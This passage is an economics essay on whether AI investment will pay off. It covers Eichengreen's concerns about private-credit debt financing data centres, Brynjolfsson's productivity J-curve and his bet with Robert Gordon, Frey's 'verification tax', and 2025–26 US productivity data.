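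He suggested two ways income could disappoint. First, people may have overhyped AI's benefits for productivity. Firms that try the most advanced models would then find them less useful than they had hoped and buy fewer tokens, the units of data AI companies use to measure usage. Second, firms may turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. They could build small models, run them on their own equipment, even a laptop, and need to rent less computing power.

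Eichengreen wasn't greatly worried about a fall in technology shares. He thought it would reduce spending and hurt specialised investment funds, but he saw little evidence that banks, insurers and other mainstream institutions were heavily exposed to AI shares. Without losses at those institutions, he thought, there would be no financial crisis.

Eichengreen was more worried about debt. Data centres cost more to build than the companies behind them have in spare cash, and much of the rent from tenants is still a long way off, so the companies borrow from private credit funds, which are non-bank lenders that negotiate loans privately. If demand for computing power is too low, some borrowers will default.

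The losses would fall first on the investors in those funds. Eichengreen pointed out that most of the money comes from pension funds, insurance companies and university endowments, though many people imagine it comes from rich families who can afford to lose it.

Insurers are also exposed because private credit firms have been buying them and can then fill their portfolios with private loans. If the loans went bad, the parent firm could put new money into the insurer, but only if it had some left. State guarantee funds could step in, but healthy insurers pay for those, and a crisis across the industry might leave none healthy enough to pay. The federal government might then have to rescue insurers, as it rescued American International Group in 2008.

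Banks are part of this chain because they lend to private credit firms and accept the firms' loans as collateral. For example, a fund might raise $6 billion from investors and borrow $4 billion from banks to hold $10 billion of loans. If the loans lost 30 percent of their value, the investors would lose half their money and the banks would lose nothing. If the fund had instead borrowed $8 billion of the $10 billion, the investors would lose everything and the banks would lose $1 billion. So the danger to banks depends on how much the funds have borrowed and how bad the defaults are.

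Private credit firms also increasingly bundle their loans and sell bonds backed by them. They divide the bonds into layers, called tranches, with first, second and third claims on the borrowers' payments. Other asset managers buy the middle layer. Eichengreen wrote that judging how close a crisis might be would require knowing how risky this layer is and who holds it, and that this information isn't available. He compared the arrangement to the mortgage securities behind the crisis of 2007–08. The structures are similar, but without the missing information he can't show that the losses would be similar in size.

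### Poor returns and slow growth

The two ways in which investors could be disappointed have very different implications for the economy, so the 2026 column does not necessarily show a new scepticism about AI and growth.

If AI's productivity benefits are overhyped, investors lose money and growth is also lower than people hoped. Investors also lose money if firms switch to cheap open-weight models, but in that case the reason is that AI has become cheaper to use. Suppose a firm spends $1 million a year on tokens and saves $3 million in other costs, then finds that a small model on its own computers does the same work for $200,000. The data centre loses $1 million in revenue, but the firm's net saving rises from $2 million to $2.8 million. More firms might use AI at the lower price, so growth could even be faster.

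Eichengreen's theory of adaptation suggests another possibility that he did not mention in the column. AI might prove as useful as its supporters hope, but only after firms have spent fifteen years reorganising. Lenders who expected repayment within five or ten years would still lose money, so even someone who expects large benefits eventually has good reason to worry about investors who have borrowed to profit from AI soon.

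A financial crisis could reduce growth, since banks that have lost money lend less. Its effect on the adoption of AI is less clear. In his 2021 account of the Depression, Eichengreen argued that firms used idle time to reorganise around earlier inventions. He did not apply that argument to an AI bust, which would do economic harm even if it sped up adoption.

### Whether his view changed

Eichengreen was cautiously hopeful in 2023, when he discussed how countries might share the gains, but worried in 2026, when his subject was who would bear the losses on loans. He has also come to treat AI as more important. In 2015 and 2021 he presented it as one of several promising advances, whereas in 2023 he expected generative AI alone to revolutionise the economy. His survey answer suggests that he held this view with only moderate confidence.

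He has given no sign that he expects a shorter delay. In the 2023 survey he gave the same historical reason for it as he had before ChatGPT, and he repeated the argument about reorganisation in April 2024. But that is his last known statement on the timing, and AI systems have improved greatly since. He neither repeated nor withdrew the argument in the October 2026 column.

Better AI would not necessarily have changed his mind, because the delay he describes depends only partly on what the technology can do. It also depends on how quickly firms can reorganise. A sufficiently capable AI system might help them reorganise faster, but Eichengreen has not said whether he thinks it would.

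## Brynjolfsson's case for a faster payoff, and the evidence

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Digital Economy Lab at Stanford, explains the delay between a new technology and its economic benefits in much the same way as Eichengreen. But he expects generative AI to bring those benefits far sooner than electricity or computers did, and in February 2026 he wrote that they were starting to appear in American data.

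### Four explanations for weak productivity growth

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2019), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson asked why productivity was growing so slowly when machine learning was improving so fast. American labour productivity grew by 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2016, less than half the 2.8 percent rate from 1995 to 2004, and growth also slowed in 28 of the 29 other countries they examined. They considered four explanations.

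One was false hopes: AI might disappoint, as nuclear power did when it failed to make electricity too cheap to meter. They replied that a few existing technologies could make a noticeable difference. If self-driving vehicles let 1.5 million drivers do the work of 3.5 million, American firms could produce the same output with 120 million workers instead of 122 million, and labour productivity would rise by 1.7 percent. The calculation assumes that the technology works and spreads, but human drivers still do most of that work in 2026.

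Another possible explanation was mismeasurement. People spend hours a day on free services such as Wikipedia, which add almost nothing to GDP. But several studies using different methods found that gaps in measurement could not explain most of the slowdown, and older statistics had gaps too. Brynjolfsson has worked on better measures for years, yet he told Paul Krugman in *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?* (2025) that mismeasurement may not even be the biggest factor.

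The gains might also be real but go to a few firms, which waste much of them competing with each other. Early uses of AI included targeted advertising and automated trading, where one company's gain is often another's loss. The gap between the best firms and average ones had indeed widened. But Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found no proof that this waste was large enough to cancel out a gain to the whole economy.

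Brynjolfsson and his co-authors favoured implementation lags as the explanation, because with lags the technology can be as good as its supporters think and the productivity figures can also be right. Firms need time to install enough of the new equipment, and more time to develop the skills and working methods that make it useful. Computers reached their long-run share of business equipment over 25 years after the invention of the integrated circuit. Within firms, the benefits of investment in information technology peaked after about seven years. Online shopping was 0.2 percent of American retail sales in 1999 and was only approaching 10 percent two decades later.

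They also found that productivity growth in one decade barely predicts growth in the next, so a weak decade is no reason to expect either another weak decade or a boom.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that the more restructuring a technology requires, the longer it takes to have its full effect. This is close to what Eichengreen calls the range of adaptation, and both accounts draw on Paul David's history of electric factories. They differ mainly on how long the delay will last this time.

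### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson later used the term "productivity J-curve" for the way reorganisation distorts the statistics. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce $10 million of goods a year, and it moves ten of them to redesigning its work around AI. It now produces $9 million of goods with the same hours, so its measured productivity falls by 10 percent. If the redesign is worth the $1 million those ten workers would otherwise have produced, the firm's true output hasn't changed. But statisticians don't count most work of this kind as investment, so the figures leave out that $1 million.

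Once the redesign is finished, the ten workers return to production and everyone produces 20 percent more than before, which brings output to $12 million. Measured productivity has risen by a third from its low point, although the true increase is 20 percent. Statisticians also attribute too much of the gain to TFP, because they never recorded the redesign as capital. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

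Brynjolfsson gave Krugman the example of the computer maker Dell. If Dell doubled its output by building a second factory, the national accounts would include the factory as an investment, but they would not include the effort of retraining workers and reorganising the existing factory to get the same increase.

*The Productivity J-Curve* estimated that allowing for the intangible investment that went with computer hardware and software would put American TFP 15.9 percent above the official figure at the end of 2017. That gap built up over decades and concerns older technology, so it doesn't measure how much firms are now investing in reorganising around AI.

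The J-curve is also hard to test with productivity figures alone, because it could explain weak productivity as firms investing and strong productivity as firms collecting the returns. Some of the early loss can be real, too. If the firm in the example abandons its redesign, it has lost $1 million, which is closer to the failed experiments Eichengreen described in 2024.

### Why generative AI might be faster

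In a January 2024 Financial Times interview with Tej Parikh, *This could be the best decade in history — or the worst*, Brynjolfsson explained why he expected a shorter delay. Electricity needed new power lines, but companies can deliver generative AI over the internet, and people can use it in plain English without learning to program. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within 60 days. Most importantly for the disagreement with Eichengreen, he said firms could get many of the benefits without changing their business processes. He thought productivity growth in the 2020s might be close to 3 percent a year, about twice the official projection.

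His main evidence was a study he did with Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of customer service agents who began using an AI tool. Their productivity rose by about 14 percent on average within a few months, and by 34 percent among the least experienced. Customers were happier and fewer agents quit.

These are good reasons to expect people to start using AI quickly, but weaker reasons to expect the full benefits quickly. Factory owners could also get something from electricity by putting a motor where the steam engine had been, but as Brynjolfsson himself tells the story, the big gains came a generation later. A 14 percent gain in a call centre could be a similarly early and limited benefit of AI.

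Brynjolfsson also told Parikh that AI may be the most general of all general-purpose technologies, since intelligence helps with every other problem. He meant this as a reason to expect a faster payoff, but under the theory in his 2019 paper, a technology that changes more of the economy should take longer to have its full effect. Both can be true only if AI speeds up the reorganising itself, for example by designing new processes or training staff. That is possible, and more plausible with the AI of late 2026 than it was in 2024, but a call-centre study can't show it.

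Brynjolfsson has also forecast early gains before. In 2021, he and Georgios Petropoulos took 5.4 percent productivity growth in one quarter as a sign of a coming boom, according to the technology blog irvingwb (2021). In January 2024, he predicted that 2024 would be a year of "harvesting". He has a commercial interest in the subject because he co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps firms adopt AI, though he says he is partly trying to make his forecast come true.

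### Checking, liability and slow institutions

Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, expects a smaller payoff. In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, 2026), he argued that computers saved time because people could rely on the results, such as a spreadsheet's arithmetic. AI can produce a legal brief or a piece of software that looks right but is wrong, so someone with expertise has to check it.

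Frey calls the time spent checking AI's work the "verification tax". If a lawyer needs ten hours to write a brief, and AI drafts it in minutes but she spends four hours checking it, she saves about six hours. If she has to look up every case and reconstruct the argument, she may save nothing. But skipping the checks is risky. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a motion with invented citations, and the opposing lawyers found them before the firm did.

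Frey thinks the customer-service tool worked well because the questions were standard and the answers easy to judge. He contrasts this with a trial in which experienced programmers took about 19 percent longer when they used AI. That trial used tools from early 2025, and AI has since become so much better at programming that the result is weak evidence of how it affects programmers' speed at the end of 2026.

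Frey's point about responsibility is more durable. Even if AI rarely makes mistakes, a hospital or law firm is still liable for the ones it does make. Courts, insurers and regulators have to decide how much checking is enough, and Frey writes that such change "does not happen at the speed of model releases". But as AI improves, firms should be able to check less safely, and in programming they can automate many of the tests. Frey has a better case for slow adoption in law, medicine and finance than for a permanently small gain across the economy.

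Eichengreen has not made this argument about verification, but it would fit his view that organisations set the pace. Even Moll and Imas, who think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, expect it to affect growth with "long and variable lags".

### What the delay is worth

If AI adds one percentage point to annual growth starting in 2026, output in 2036 will be about 10 percent higher than without it. If the extra growth starts in 2033, the earliest year in Eichengreen's survey answer, output in 2036 will be only about 3 percent higher. Over those ten years, the delay would reduce the country's total output by roughly half a year's worth.

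By 2053 the gains would be about 31 percent with the early start and 22 percent with the late one. So the length of the delay matters much less over the century than it does for the next ten years of government budgets. CSIS cites an official estimate that a lasting change of 0.1 percentage points in productivity growth shifts the federal deficit by about $300 billion over a decade. At that rate, a full point would be worth about $3 trillion, and most of that would be lost if the growth began in 2033. Eichengreen had this risk in mind in 2021 when he advised against spending productivity gains before they arrived.

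Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) calculated that American GDP would have been about $4.2 trillion higher at the end of 2019 if productivity growth had not slowed after 2005.

### The productivity figures of 2025 and 2026

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. He said the economy was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase" (Fortune, 2026), but added that confirming a trend would take several more periods of sustained growth.

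He based the estimate partly on new employment data. Carrigan (2026), in *The AI-productivity pay off is here and it's slightly terrifying*, quotes him explaining that the government had lowered its figure for job growth by about 403,000 while GDP remained strong, growing at 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter. If fewer people produced the same output, output per worker must have been higher.

But the revision can't account for much of the increase. American payrolls include about 160 million jobs, so removing 403,000 raises output per worker by only a quarter of a percentage point. The revision also may not be fully reliable. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* points out that many firms include unauthorised immigrants in their reported headcount, but the unemployment insurance records behind the revised figures leave them out. If those people are still working, the revised figures understate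 hours and overstate productivity.

The output figure also looks too high. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), updated in August, shows business output growing at an annual rate of 2.2 percent in that quarter. Business output isn't the same as GDP, but the gap between the two figures is large.

Even if the 2.7 percent figure for 2025 is right, productivity grew just as fast in 2024, according to official figures reported in Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025). Goldman Sachs estimated in early 2025 that only about 6 percent of American companies were using generative AI, and its economist Joseph Briggs called the economy-wide effects "quite negligible". Something other than generative AI probably caused most of the growth in 2024, and the same cause could have continued into 2025.

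Productivity growth since then has been uneven. The San Francisco Fed's table shows labour productivity in the business sector rising at annual rates of 0.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 1.2 percent in the second. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports a 3.6 percent rise for nonfarm businesses, but only 0.3 percent in manufacturing. Nonfarm business productivity rose 2.1 percent over the year to that quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. This is respectable, but not yet the sustained acceleration Brynjolfsson wanted to see.

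### Better technology or harder work

Labour productivity also rises when firms use their workers and machines more intensively. In *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, Li (2026) excluded this effect and that of extra investment from her TFP figures for the American business sector, to isolate the effect of better technology.

| Average growth per year | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
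| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour productivity | 3.3% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| TFP | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

Labour productivity growth has therefore already reached the 2.5 percent that Furman expects. But TFP accounts for only 0.2 points of the one-point increase since the earlier period. Most of the rest came from investment and more intensive use. Some of that investment is in data centres, so AI has contributed to growth, but building them is different from customers becoming more productive by using them.

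The most recent figures are weaker. TFP grew by 1.1 percent over the four quarters to mid-2026, but fell by 0.4 percent once the San Francisco Fed adjusted for how hard firms were using their workers and equipment. Frey cites an earlier reading of 0.2 percent from the adjusted series and calls it labour productivity, but the series measures TFP. The series is noisy, and a fall over one year doesn't mean that technology got worse.

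Weak TFP is evidence against the claim that the harvest has begun, because measured TFP should be unusually strong in a harvest phase, as it was in the late 1990s. Weak TFP is still consistent with the J-curve, since firms may be doing a lot of reorganising that the statistics omit.

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) used a statistical model to estimate the probability that the United States had entered a lasting period of fast productivity growth. With data to the end of 2025, the probability was 57 percent based on labour productivity and 21 percent based on TFP. When the economists gave the model only data up to 1997, when a real boom was beginning, it showed a similar split, with labour productivity again giving the higher probability. They saw this as a reason for cautious optimism.

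Philip Luck of CSIS thinks the comparison with the 1990s is wrong. In that boom, output growth rose to about 5 percent a year. Since 2022, output has grown at about its earlier pace while growth in hours worked has slowed sharply, which looks more like the recovery after 2009. He argues that firms kept too many workers during the pandemic and have since been returning their workforces to normal size. Industries that had held on to the most workers later cut growth in hours the most, and none of six measures of AI exposure predicted which industries would do so. If he is right, the productivity gains will stop once the adjustment is over.

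Luck's industry data end in 2024, so they can rule out a large early effect of AI but not one that began in 2025. Li's comparison runs through 2025 and is only slightly more encouraging. Professional services, among the heaviest users of AI in Census Bureau surveys, contributed more to productivity growth than before the pandemic, but information, finance and education, where adoption is also high, did not.

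FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) is more positive about one of those industries. It reports that productivity in the information sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. The difference from Li's result may come from the periods and measures used. The sector also includes software companies, and Carollo and colleagues found that AI developers now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output, so some of the growth may come from selling AI rather than using it.

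Carollo and colleagues judged that the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly began before generative AI could have caused it. They still think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity. They found that adoption was growing rapidly, but most firms were using AI lightly or not at all in mid-2026, so few firms can have reorganised their work around it yet.

Daniel Rock, Brynjolfsson's co-author, offers another interpretation in McAfee's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* (2026). He says that the AI now raising productivity is probably the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is still too new to have a visible effect. If so, machine learning took about ten years to raise productivity. The same delay after ChatGPT's release would end in late 2032, almost exactly when Eichengreen's window begins.

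### The bet with Robert Gordon

Brynjolfsson has a public bet with Robert Gordon, the economist whose pessimism about new technology Eichengreen rejected in 2014. Brynjolfsson wins if American productivity growth in private nonfarm business averages more than 1.8 percent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. The loser gives $400 to charity. Gordon considered 1.8 percent out of line with the historical record, and growth had averaged only 1.1 percent in the 2010s.

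Brynjolfsson was ahead in March 2025, according to Marketplace, and probably still is, since growth over the latest year was above the 1.8 percent threshold. On the prediction site Metaculus, just 14 forecasters gave him a 66 percent chance of winning in *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year*.

The bet is a good test of Gordon's pessimism about the decade, but its result will reveal little about how soon generative AI raises productivity. Gordon and Brynjolfsson made the bet before ChatGPT existed, and Brynjolfsson could win because of pandemic staffing, data-centre construction or older software. Either result could be consistent with Eichengreen's forecast, because the period in which he expects AI's benefits starts more than three years after the bet ends.
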